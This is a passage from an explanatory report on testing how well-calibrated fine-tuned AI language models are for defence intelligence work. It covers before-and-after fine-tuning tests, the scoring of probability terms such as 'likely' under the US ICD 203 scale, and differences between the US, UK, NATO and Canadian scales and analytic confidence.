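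Companies have done similar work. In November 2024, Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it had trained on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy. Scale offered it for tasks such as planning operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses. EdgeRunner AI, whose models can run on a laptop without a network connection, adapted OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. It tested the adapted model on subjects including combat arms, combat medicine and cyber operations, and compared it with GPT-5.

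Knowledge scores such as these don't measure calibration. It is unclear whether any of the three developers measured it, so a buyer should ask for any calibration results and the confidence figures used to calculate them.

Studies in other fields give some idea of how training affects a model's confidence, but applying them to defence is inference. Xiao and colleagues found that supervised training on questions with known answers in a specialist field, such as medicine, greatly reduced overconfidence in wrong answers. A model trained this way on doctrine may therefore become better calibrated on doctrine.

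The improvement may be limited to the kind of question used in training. Damani and colleagues found that training with ordinary rewards on one set of questions made calibration worse on six others. When they trained on mathematics instead, the ECE on other subjects rose from 0.45 to 0.49. Training can also lower accuracy. A version first trained to imitate 500 worked examples was right on only 43.8 percent of questions outside mathematics, compared with 50.9 percent without that step, possibly because the step damaged what the model had learned earlier.

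Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts reduced invented answers at first but later increased them. A military model learns many such facts, including unit designations and equipment codes that may appear in only one document. Doctrine is also mostly written as firm instruction, and a model trained on it may answer intelligence questions in the same firm tone, which the evidence rarely supports.

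### A before-and-after test

To find out which training step changed a model's confidence, a tester needs saved copies of the model from before and after each step: the base model if it exists, the commercial model the contractor started from, and every version the contractor trained. A defence buyer can require these copies in the contract. If the starting model is available only through an interface, the tester can still compare it with the adapted version, as long as the vendor confirms that the two differ only in the adaptation.

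The tester should give every version of the model the same questions, with the same wording, documents and settings. Neither the questions nor close copies of them should be in the training data. Base models can't use a chat format properly, so the tester should run the tuned versions both with and without it, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did. Otherwise, the effect of the format could be mistaken for an effect of training. The tester should also score stated confidence and token probabilities separately, because a training step may improve one and harm the other.

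The results also need splitting by topic. These invented figures show why:

| Topic (equal numbers of questions) | Accuracy before and after | Average confidence before and after | Overconfidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine covered in training | 60%, 80% | 75%, 88% | 15, 8 points |
| Intelligence judgments not covered | 58%, 59% | 72%, 86% | 14, 27 points |
| General knowledge | 78%, 76% | 84%, 90% | 6, 14 points |

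On the judgments an intelligence staff would want from the model, training raised its confidence by 14 points but its accuracy by only one. The training mostly made the model sound surer on these judgments, so its confidence is now a much less reliable guide to whether it is right. A vendor could still present the training as a reasonable trade by citing the overall results, in which accuracy rises by about six points and overconfidence by about five.

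When a topic has few questions, such patterns can appear by chance. Suppose fine-tuning turns a tenth of the answers from wrong to right and another tenth from right to wrong. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the change in accuracy is about nine percentage points, and with 400 it is about four. A tester who can't write 400 questions on every topic should concentrate on the two or three topics that matter most.

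Evaluators should count refusals separately, because training a model to stop refusing can change its measured overconfidence. Commercial models decline some questions about weapons and violence, and a contractor may train a model to answer them. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 80 percent of the other 70 right, with an average confidence of 85 percent. After training, it answers all 100. Its accuracy and confidence on the original 70 stay the same, but it gets only half of the other 30 right, also with an average confidence of 85 percent. Its overall accuracy is now 71 percent, and its overconfidence has risen from 5 points to 14.

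The tester should therefore compare the versions on the questions both answered, then score the newly answered ones separately. "I don't know" should be counted separately from policy refusals, since only the former is evidence of the model's uncertainty. If fine-tuning makes "I don't know" disappear and the new answers are mostly wrong, the model has learned to guess. The contractor can then change the rewards or the examples and run the same questions again. Adjusting the probabilities without retraining may improve the figures, but it won't restore the "I don't know" answers.

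## Testing a model's use of intelligence probability terms

Intelligence assessments usually state probabilities in words, such as "likely" or "almost certain". A tester can score these words only if each one stands for a known range of probabilities. US intelligence agencies have an official scale that sets those ranges. However, a model can use a word for a probability outside its official range, or its predictions can be wrong more often than the range allows.

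### From Kent's table to an official scale

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 percent, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from about 20 to 80 percent.

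Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, made a table of odds for five terms. "Probable", for example, meant 75 percent, give or take about 12 percentage points. They wanted analysts to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the table gave language a false precision. The table did not become a common standard at the time.

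The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) went further in the 1970s. It printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates and in January 1976 began a trial of percentages in some reports (Marchio, 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*). Most of the readers who answered a survey liked the percentages, but only 128 of 750 answered. The agency kept using them in one series of reports until at least August 1977.

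The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the current US scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of terms and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
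| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The U.S. Intelligence Community's page on the standards dates the latest revision to June 2023. The technical amendments since 2015 concern training and the ombuds who handles analysts' complaints, and do not change the scale of probability terms. Other countries have their own scales. The directive has a separate rule for statements such as "high confidence".

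A model's training data probably contains many conflicting uses of these words. An event with an 85 percent chance is "probable" in Kent's table but "very likely" under the directive. Everyday usage can differ even more from the directive. Ballon (2026), in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, imagines a doctor who calls a side effect "unlikely" and means a chance of 1 or 2 percent, whereas the directive defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent.

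### Meaning and outcomes

A tester has two things to check. The meaning test asks whether the model means by "likely" what the directive means, a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The outcome test asks whether 55 to 80 percent of the statements the model calls "likely" turn out true. Only the outcome test measures calibration. These invented results show that a model can pass either test and fail the other:

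| What the model means by "likely" | Share of its "likely" statements that are true | Meaning test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | pass | pass |
| 70% | 45% | pass | fail |
| 85% | 70% | fail | pass |
| 85% | 86% | fail | fail |

The model in the second row applies the scale correctly but is overconfident, so teaching it the directive would not help. The model in the third row assigns its statements a probability of 85 percent, which is too high, but then picks a word that is too weak for 85 percent, so the two errors cancel. Readers who know the directive get a fair impression from this model's own judgments, but they may get a false one when it summarizes someone else's report, because it will interpret an analyst's "likely" as 85 percent and may write "very likely" in the summary.

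The last model fails both tests even though its probabilities are almost perfectly calibrated. Only its choice of word is wrong, and software could correct that if the model also gave the probability as a number.

### What models mean by the words

Early language models barely connected these words to probabilities. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested models on pairs of sentences for which people had estimated how likely the second was, given the first. The models had to choose between a suitable probability word and one that was at least 40 percentage points off. GPT-2 chose correctly 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while people chose correctly about 90 percent of the time. Another model, RoBERTa, improved from 53 to 84 percent after training on such examples. These models were much smaller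 than current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

GPT-4 had a much better grasp of the words but often read them as stronger than people do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities several models gave for 17 expressions with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median matched people's for "almost certain" but was 15 points away for "likely". According to Ballon, the models and people differed on 13 of the 17 expressions in the version published in *npj Complexity* in 2026. Ballon also reports that people took "likely" to mean about two thirds, while GPT-4 often took it to mean about four fifths.

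Those differences are measured against ordinary usage, but an intelligence tester needs to compare the model's numbers with the directive's bands. Two thirds is near the middle of the directive's band for "likely", and four fifths is at its upper edge. GPT-4 might therefore pass a test of the term's meaning on average while giving many individual answers above the band.

GPT-4's estimates also changed with the language of the prompt. Its median for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between English and Chinese prompts, and its median for "we doubt" differed by 40. A tool that reads foreign reports may therefore change a probability in translation, so testers should try it in the languages it will handle.

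The newest comparison covers 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked each model ten times for the number that matched each of 11 probability expressions. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher numbers. "Possible" produced the most disagreement. The models averaged about 51 percent for it, compared with about 37 percent for people in older studies.

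The directive's bands for "unlikely" and "likely" mirror each other, so their midpoints add up to 100 percent. The models' averages for the two words added up to about 96 percent and people's to 85, so the models were closer to the directive in this respect. This doesn't show that either of the models' averages was inside its band, because two errors in opposite directions could produce the same sum.

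Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was 26.8 points for the small GPT-5.4 nano and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. A model that always answered 50 would be off by about 25. A contractor that puts a small model on a laptop for field use should therefore not assume that it handles these words as well as a large model from the same company.

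Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent but sometimes caused new errors. In one run, GPT-5.4 nano's reasoning led it to assign a 90 percent chance to "impossible".

These prompts contained single words and did not mention the directive. A tester should use whole sentences, because the content of a sentence affects the probability a model assigns to the term. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when they treated the accompanying statement as true. People did this too, but much less. A model that already assigns a high probability to an invasion might therefore interpret an analyst's "unlikely" as a higher probability than the analyst intended.

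In a reasonable test of meaning, the tester puts each of the directive's 14 terms into a range of sentences, some plausible and some not, and asks the model what probability the writer meant. The tester then gives the model probabilities well inside each band and asks for the matching term. If the deployed tool's instructions include the directive's table, the tester should run the test with and without the table, since a model may apply the scale correctly only when the table is in its instructions.

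### What readers take from the words

Even a model that passes both tests can mislead readers who don't know the scale. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one stating that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. The researchers compared each person's range with the directive's by dividing the overlap by the total span of the two. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent, the overlap with the directive's 5 to 20 percent was 10 points and the total span was 19, so the agreement was 53 percent.

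| How participants could see the directive's ranges | Average agreement | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| By holding the mouse over the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets in the sentence | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up helped little, partly because fewer than half of the participants used them. Across all formats, agreement was lowest for "unlikely". The participants were not people who read intelligence reports, who may know the scale better, but the remedy is simple enough to use anyway. A developer can have the tool write "very likely (80–95%)" every time it uses the term.

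Stating the percentage range for a term makes its meaning clear to the reader, but it doesn't make the judgment better calibrated. It may even make poor calibration matter more, because a reader who once took "very likely" to mean 70 percent will now expect at least 80.

### A band test

Little published evidence shows how often statements come true when a model attaches intelligence probability terms to them. The closest study is Duan, Liu and colleagues' *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which had models answer questions using expressions of uncertainty and then fitted a score to each expression based on whether the answers were correct. On science quiz questions, GPT-4o's "almost certain" scored 0.68, compared with the 0.92 that people give the phrase. Its "very likely" scored 0.36, compared with 0.85.

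Duan and colleagues describe this as a difference in meaning, but the scores are based on whether answers were correct, so they are evidence about outcomes. They are not simple success rates, because the method averages the scores when an answer contains several expressions and moves the scores of similar expressions closer together. "Likely" scored exactly zero, and "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all had the same score, which suggests that the model used some of these phrases too rarely for a reliable estimate. The study is a reason to test GPT-4o's terms, but its scores can't be used to correct them.

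A direct test is simpler. The tester collects every statement that the model called "very likely", waits for the outcomes and compares the share that came true with the band. Suppose that 28 of 40 came true, or 70 percent. The band starts at 80, so the model looks overconfident, but it may have been unlucky. If each statement really had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the probability of 28 or fewer coming true would be

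$$P(X \le 28) = \sum_{i=0}^{28}\binom{40}{i}\,0.8^{\,i}\,0.2^{\,40-i} \approx 0.09.$$

A model at the bottom edge of the "very likely" band would get 28 or fewer of 40 right about 9 percent of the time, so the result is a warning sign but not a clear failure. If 140 of 200 came true, the share would still be 70 percent, but a calibrated model would do so badly less than once in a thousand tests. With a 95 percent margin of error, the true rate is between about 55 and 82 percent for 28 of 40, and between about 63 and 76 percent for 140 of 200. The second range is entirely inside the band for "likely", so a model with that result is saying "very likely" when it should say "likely".

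A small test can also pass a poorly calibrated model. Suppose the tester fails a model only when a result that low or lower would occur less than 5 percent of the time at a true rate of 80 percent. With 40 judgments, this rule would catch a model whose true rate is 70 percent only about 42 percent of the time, so a pass is weak evidence of good calibration. The rule would catch the same model about 70 percent of the time with 100 judgments and more than 90 percent of the time with 200.

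For terms above even odds, a share of events that happen below the term's probability band suggests overconfidence, and a share above it suggests underconfidence. The reverse is true for "unlikely" and the terms below it. For example, if half of the events that a model labels "unlikely" happen, the model was overconfident that they would not.

The tester cannot control how often a model uses each term, so 500 questions may produce 200 uses of "likely" and six of "almost certain". A short trial run will show roughly how many questions each band needs. Bands near certainty need fewer judgments to reveal poor calibration, because errors there should be rare. If five of 40 statements that a model called "almost certain" were false, the model would fail the test at the 5 percent significance level.

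A model whose true rates all sat exactly on the edges of the seven bands would still fail at least one of seven independent tests by chance about 30 percent of the time. Counting a band as failed only when its p-value is below 0.7 percent lowers this to about 5 percent overall, and a result of 140 out of 200 would still fail.

### What the bands hide

The bands are wide, and a good average can hide bad judgments. Suppose a model calls 100 statements "likely", 50 about troop movements and 50 about official visits. If 40 percent of the first group and 95 percent of the second come true, the overall rate is about 68 percent and the model passes, although "likely" was the wrong word for both subjects. Splitting the results by subject would reveal this if there were enough judgments on each.

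Even a correct term leaves out information that a commander might need. "Likely" covers both 57 and 78 percent, but a commander whose threshold for evacuating a base is 70 percent would evacuate only at 78.

A smaller problem is that adjacent ranges in the directive share endpoints. An 80 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely", so the tester should decide before the test to accept either term. It is also pointless to worry about a model whose "very likely" statements come true 79 percent of the time, because reliably telling 79 percent from 80 would take roughly 10,000 judgments and hardly any decision depends on the difference.

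Terms outside the scale cause more trouble because a model can avoid being scored by using them. "We cannot rule out an attack" is true whenever the chance is above zero, so no outcome can prove it wrong. Readers will still attach some probability to such phrases. In a 1964 survey published by the CIA, analysts and policy staff disagreed too much about "might", "could" and "serious possibility" for any of them to have a settled meaning. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a research review, reports that people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities from 17 to 89 percent.

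The tester should not turn "may" into 50 percent, since the model never gave that figure, and should not drop these judgments from the results. If a model uses the directive's terms on 120 of 200 questions and "may" on the other 80, the tester should report the result for the 120 and also state that 40 percent of the answers could not be scored. Those 80 may well include the hardest questions. Kent would have allowed "possible" for events whose odds nobody can estimate, so some such answers may be justified, but a model that gives one on nearly every hard question is of little use for warning.

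Some models may avoid the extreme terms instead. A model that calls everything "likely" will pass if 70 percent of the statements happen to be true, but it has no resolution, and a commander would read that an attack is "likely" when the evidence makes it almost certain. Counting how often the model used each term will usually reveal this problem. Duan and colleagues found that smaller models used a narrower range of expressions than larger ones, so the check matters most for smaller models.

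### Asking for a number as well

Many of these problems shrink if the model has to give a number with each term, such as "very likely (90 percent)". The same outcomes are then much stronger evidence of overconfidence. If 28 of 40 "very likely" statements come true and the model gave no numbers, the tester has to allow for the possibility that the term meant only 80 percent. A calibrated model would then get a result this low by chance in about 9 percent of tests. If the model wrote 90 percent each time, that would happen in only about one in 2,600 tests.

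Numbers also let the tester calculate the Brier score and ECE, which need a probability for each statement. The tester could use the midpoint of each band instead, but this treats estimates of 56 percent and 79 percent as the same. For a calibrated probability at the edge of the "likely" band, using the midpoint adds about 0.016 to the expected Brier score, far more than rounding to the nearest five percent does.

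Having both the word and the number also helps to find the cause of a failure. If a model writes "likely (85 percent)" and 86 percent of those statements come true, the number is right but the word is wrong. If it writes "likely (70 percent)" and 45 percent come true, the word fits the number but both are too high. Checking only the words against outcomes would reveal an error in each case, but not whether the model had misapplied the scale or misjudged the evidence.

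However, asking for a number can change which term the model chooses. A model that has just written "90 percent" may choose "very likely" to match, when it would otherwise have written "likely". The tester can put each question to the model twice, in separate conversations, once asking for the term alone and once asking for the term and a number. If the terms often differ, the scores for the numbers don't apply to a tool that shows only words. For such a tool, the band test on the words that analysts see should remain the main result.

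The number also has to come from the model's judgment of the question. If software adds "(80–95%)" after every "very likely", readers will understand the term better, but the tester learns nothing more than from the term alone. The same is true if a model always writes 87% next to "very likely". A tester can detect this by checking, within each band, how much the numbers vary and whether statements with higher numbers come true more often.

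## Choosing a probability scale for coalition work

A model can use "likely" correctly under the US directive and still mislead a NATO headquarters, because NATO ties the word to a different range. Allied staffs also read one another's reports, so terms from several scales end up in the same file. Anyone testing a model for coalition work has to choose which scale to score against and check that the model doesn't confuse one scale with another.

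### Four official scales

The British scale began as a common yardstick that Defence Intelligence, the UK's military intelligence organisation, developed in the early 2000s. The current version is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose standards apply across the UK's intelligence assessment community. NATO's scale is in *AJP-2.1*, its doctrine on intelligence procedures. The Canadian ranges below come from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*, and other Canadian agencies may use different ranges.

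| US | UK | NATO | Canada (cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, 1–5% | remote chance, 0–5% | highly unlikely, under 10% | almost no chance, 1–9% |
| very unlikely, 5–20% | highly unlikely, 10–20% | | very unlikely, 10–24% |
| unlikely, 20–45% | unlikely, 25–35% | unlikely, 10–40% | unlikely, 25–39% |
| roughly even chance, 45–55% | realistic possibility, 40–50% | even chance, 40–60% | roughly even chance, 40–59% |
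| likely, 55–80% | likely, 55–75% | likely, 60–90% | likely, 60–74% |
| very likely, 80–95% | highly likely, 80–90% | | very likely, 75–89% |
| almost certain, 95–99% | almost certain, 95–100% | highly likely, over 90% | almost certainly, 90–99% |

The NATO column follows a ratification draft. A commercial catalogue lists NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016) as the current agreement on this doctrine, but a tester should check the ranges in the edition the headquarters uses.

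The UK scale has six gaps between its bands, which together cover 30 of the 100 percentage points. A probability of 77 percent falls between "likely" and "highly likely", and exactly 50 percent also has no term. PHIA marks most of the limits as approximate, so an analyst can presumably round to the nearest band. Scoring software needs an exact rule, and one reasonable choice is to extend each band to the middle of each adjacent gap, so that "highly likely" covers 77.5 to 92.5 percent. The tester should choose the rule before seeing any outcomes, because it can determine whether a model passes.

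The bands also differ in width. "Likely" spans 30 points on NATO's scale, 25 on the US scale, 20 on the UK's and 14 on the Canadian one. A wide band makes a calibration test easier for a model to pass but gives a commander less information. Its midpoint is also a poorer substitute for a numerical probability. If a calibrated probability lies at the edge of the "likely" band, scoring the midpoint instead adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score on NATO's scale and only about 0.005 on the Canadian one.

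The most dangerous difference between scales is that they define the same words differently. "Highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent in a British report and more than 90 percent in a NATO one, so the two ranges barely overlap. The ranges for "highly unlikely" barely overlap either. Some words have no defined range. The Canadian assessment lists "possibly" among its probability qualifiers, but its chart doesn't include the word.

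### What happens to one probability

These seven probabilities show where the scales disagree:

| Probability | US | UK | NATO | Canada (cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | very unlikely | gap | highly unlikely | almost no chance |
| 15% | very unlikely | highly unlikely | unlikely | very unlikely |
| 42% | unlikely | realistic possibility | even chance | roughly even chance |
| 58% | likely | likely | even chance | roughly even chance |
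| 77% | likely | gap | likely | very likely |
| 85% | very likely | highly likely | likely | very likely |
| 92% | very likely | gap | highly likely | almost certainly |

The row for 42 percent may matter most for warning. An American commander would read that an attack is "unlikely" and a British one that it is a "realistic possibility", so they might well prepare differently.

The choice of scale can also decide a test result. If 58 percent of a model's "likely" statements come true, the result falls within the US and UK bands but below the NATO and Canadian ones. Falling below those bands is, by itself, weak evidence against the model. With 100 independent statements, a model whose true rate was 60 percent would get 58 or fewer right about 38 percent of the time, and reliably distinguishing a true rate of 58 percent from one of 60 percent would take several thousand statements.

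The differences are larger when someone copies a term from one scale to another. Suppose a model using the UK scale calls 200 statements "highly likely" and 170 come true, which is 85 percent and the middle of the UK band. If a coalition summary repeats the term and its readers apply NATO's range, they will expect more than 180 to come true. If the true rate were 90 percent, 170 or fewer would come true only about 2 percent of the time, so a tester using the NATO band would fail a model that had judged the evidence well.

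Such errors can build up as a judgment moves between staffs. Suppose a British analyst puts the chance of a cyberattack at 85 percent and writes "highly likely". A model copies the phrase into a NATO summary, where it means more than 90 percent. Canadian cyber staff correctly convert that to "almost certainly", which an American reader understands as at least 95 percent. The probability has risen by at least ten points without new evidence.

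Converting the range instead of copying the word prevents this, but only some terms fit inside a single NATO band. Six of the seven UK terms do, and "likely" doesn't because it starts at 55 percent. All seven Canadian terms fit, except at a probability of exactly 90 percent. Only three of the seven US terms fit. The US term "very likely", for instance, could be either "likely" or "highly likely" on NATO's scale, and a model without the original number can only guess which.

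### Why the scales differ and how people read them

The agencies chose their ranges in different ways. PHIA says academic research informed the UK ranges, which match an average reader's understanding of each term in context as closely as possible. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says it based its percentages on logic, available information, prior judgments and methods that improve estimates, not on statistical analysis. These scales don't all approximate a single correct range for "likely", so a tester can't choose between them by asking which one is right.

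Analysts don't always follow their own scale. Dhami (2018) found that they used widely varying language to express uncertainty, left out some phrases in official lexicons, and may use others differently from their official meanings. A British label on a report therefore makes it more probable, but not certain, that "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent. Where possible, the tester should ask the report's author what probability the term stood for.

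The best evidence on how readers outside the United States interpret the US scale comes from Wintle and colleagues, though their study was not about coalitions. Only 3 percent of their participants came from the United States and more than half were Australian, so the 32 percent agreement with the US scale, measured when participants could not see the official ranges, came mostly from foreign readers. Allied officers may do better than members of the public, but training may not be enough. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which even weather forecasters, who learn a number for each phrase, converted phrases differently in different contexts.

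The 32 percent figure also understates how well readers did. Someone who took "very likely" to mean 82 to 88 percent would be entirely within the US band but score only 40 percent, because the measure penalises a range for being narrower than the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data and called the measure unduly punitive, but reached the same main conclusion, that the methods intelligence organisations use don't get writers and readers to understand the terms the same way. A coalition that adopts one scale should therefore also print the range beside each term.

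### Numbers, one scale or several

A coalition tester can score the probability the model gives for each question and convert it to words only for display. Software looks up the right term for each country's readers. The whole coalition can then use one set of outcomes, and the lookup can't mix up the scales.

The main objection to using numbers comes from doctrine. PHIA uses terms instead of numbers in assessments because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent may look more precise than it is. That concern is reasonable for finished products, but a tester can still keep numbers in a log that customers never see. A more practical limit is that the scores apply only to a tool that works this way.

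A single scale is simpler for readers. In a NATO headquarters, the obvious choice is NATO's own, whose five wide bands each collect judgments faster than seven narrow ones would. But the NATO scale calls both 62 and 88 percent "likely", and nobody can recover the difference later. When the judgment goes back to London, NATO's "likely" could mean either "likely" or "highly likely" on the UK scale. PHIA's common analytical standards allow terms from other scales if the analyst states and explains their meaning.

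Testing each scale separately shows how well the model handles the words that each country's staff will see. The tester can put the same questions to the model under each set of instructions, which reduces the number of new outcomes needed. But the four scales have 26 bands in total, which raises the risk of failing at least one by chance from about 30 percent for the seven US bands to about 74 percent. To keep that risk to about 5 percent, the tester would have to fail a band only when its p-value is below 0.2 percent, which makes real faults harder to detect. Because the four tests share the same outcomes, passing all of them does not provide four independent confirmations.

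For most coalitions, the main result should come from scoring the tool's numerical probabilities, because this uses the outcomes most efficiently and doesn't depend on where an agency drew the boundaries of its probability bands. The tester should add a test of meaning for every scale the tool will read or write. If the tool produces only words, the main result has to be a band test on the scale its readers use.

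### Tests for mixed scales

Published results offer little guidance on whether models can switch between official scales, so a coalition will probably have to run its own tests. Tang and colleagues asked models what probability words meant without giving them a doctrinal scale, as did Petridis and colleagues in a newer comparison.

One test gives the model the same evidence with instructions to use different scales. The tester takes about 100 files of reports and, in separate conversations, asks the model to assess each under the US, UK, NATO and Canadian scales, giving both a term and a number. The number should stay the same even where the scales call for different terms. If the average is 76 percent under US instructions and 82 under NATO's, and repeated runs under the same instructions differ by only a point or two, the scale is affecting the model's judgment of the evidence. The tester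 should also repeat some of the questions without asking for a number, since having to give one may change the term.

A shorter version leaves out the evidence and gives the model a probability to put into words. The seven values in the table above are useful here because a model that ignores its instructions will get some of them wrong. At 85 percent, for example, a model following NATO's scale should write "likely", and "highly likely" would suggest that it was using the British scale or everyday English. The values need to cross several boundaries between terms, because a model may keep using the same phrase as the probability rises. GPT-4 often did this in one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, where it chose a phrase for the chance that a new measurement would fall within some range, given a sample of earlier ones. It was more consistent with five phrases to choose from on one measure,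 and with three on another. GPT-4 is now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will do equally well on NATO's five terms and the UK's seven.

In another test, the tester gives the model two reports that each call an attack "highly likely", one labelled British and one labelled NATO, and asks what probability each writer meant. When the tester swaps the labels, the answers should swap too. If they stay the same, the model isn't using the source to interpret the phrase. If the tester removes the labels, a good answer would say that the scale is unknown.

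The tester should then ask the model to summarize the allies' reports, because a model may explain the scales correctly when asked and still confuse them when it writes. An American "very likely" and a NATO "likely" can both stand for 85 percent, in which case a summary that says the allies disagree is wrong. A summary may also miss a real difference between two estimates because both reports say "highly likely." To score the summary fairly, the tester needs to know the probability behind each report, which is easiest if the reports are invented.

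Translation needs to be tested separately. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's median probability for "we doubt" differed by 65 percentage points between English and Chinese prompts. Given the same Chinese prompts, GPT-4 and ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, also gave medians for "almost certain" that were 7.5 points apart, more than the width of the US band for that term. These models are old and each median came from only 15 answers, but such differences could still matter because a coalition may well use one model to translate a report and another to analyse it.

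To test whether a model preserves the meaning of probability terms, a coalition can have it translate sentences containing each official term, then ask analysts who work in the second language what probability they take from the result. Their answers can be compared with the range in the original scale. Translating a report into French and back is not enough, because a model can make opposite errors in the two directions and return the original word. Each sentence should be tested in two versions, one with the term alone and one with its range in brackets, such as "highly likely (80–90%)". If the analysts' answers match the original range only in the second version, the coalition can require ranges in every report it shares, which would be much easier than retraining the model.

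## Separating likelihood, analytic confidence and source reliability

The official scales cover only likelihood, the chance that a statement is true. An intelligence report may also give a level of analytic confidence, meaning how well founded the likelihood estimate is, and may grade the reliability of its sources. A model can get any one of these right and the others wrong.

A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and someone who knows the coin is fair can state this with high analytic confidence. An analyst might also put the chance that a little-known faction will attack next week at 50 percent because no evidence favours either answer. That estimate deserves low confidence, and one intercepted order could move it to 90 percent. If an informant says the faction will attack, the informant's past record is a separate consideration, because a source who is usually right may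 know nothing about this faction.

A calibration score can't show whether two equal likelihoods are held with different analytic confidence. If half the coins in a test land heads and half the factions attack, a model that assigns 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated on both.

### The rule in ICD 203

ICD 203, the directive that sets the US probability terms, also calls for analysts to state their confidence in the basis for each major judgment. That confidence may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. But the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood, "to avoid confusion". A research note from the National Intelligence University describes questions from senior readers that showed they were confused when both appeared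 in one sentence.

"We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" therefore breaks the rule. A model could instead write, "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment because three independent sources describe the brigade returning to barracks." Software can find sentences that break the rule, but a model can follow it and still confuse likelihood with confidence. If a model attaches "high confidence" to nearly every "very likely" judgment and "low confidence" to nearly every "roughly even chance", a commander learns almost nothing new from the confidence level.

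A tester shouldn't expect the two to be completely unrelated, though. For an analyst who updates correctly, possible future estimates must average out to today's estimate $p$, so their standard deviation can be at most

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

When an analyst updates a probability $p$ by Bayes' rule, the standard deviation of the change is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This limit is 50 percentage points when $p$ is 50 percent but only about 10 when $p$ is 99 percent, so new evidence will rarely change a near-certain estimate much. Irwin and Mandel found in 2023 that both analysts and non-experts treat probability and confidence as related.

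A near-certain judgment can rest on thin evidence. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush on a suspected Syrian reactor at al-Kibar. Hayden had no doubt that the reactor belonged to a weapons program, but he reported low confidence because he could not find the program's other parts. Bush decided not to strike because the administration's policy of preemption required an imminent threat, which was hard to justify with low confidence.

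### Three parts of analytic confidence

The al-Kibar case comes from Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, who argue that official definitions of confidence mix several ideas. US guidelines count the number of sources, for example, although a single decisive source can be enough. They divide analytic confidence into three parts:

- Reliability of available evidence is how far the estimate depends on facts about the case, as opposed to the analyst's prior assumptions.
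- Range of reasonable opinion is how widely informed people could disagree about the probability.
- Responsiveness to new information is how much further work could change the estimate in the time available. High responsiveness means low confidence.

The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95 percent, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60 percent. In autumn 2010, President Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound. By the following spring, the agency had run out of practical ways to collect it, so waiting was unlikely to change the estimate but gave the occupants more time to leave. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the only major element of uncertainty that had changed since autumn was responsiveness, or how much new intelligence could be expected to shift the estimate.

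A 2016 survey of 223 military officers and civilian officials at the National War College tested whether decision-makers use these distinctions. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel. In the rescue, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60 or 75 percent. The descriptions also varied at random in how much reliable evidence the analysts had, whether they disagreed and whether more work could change their estimate.

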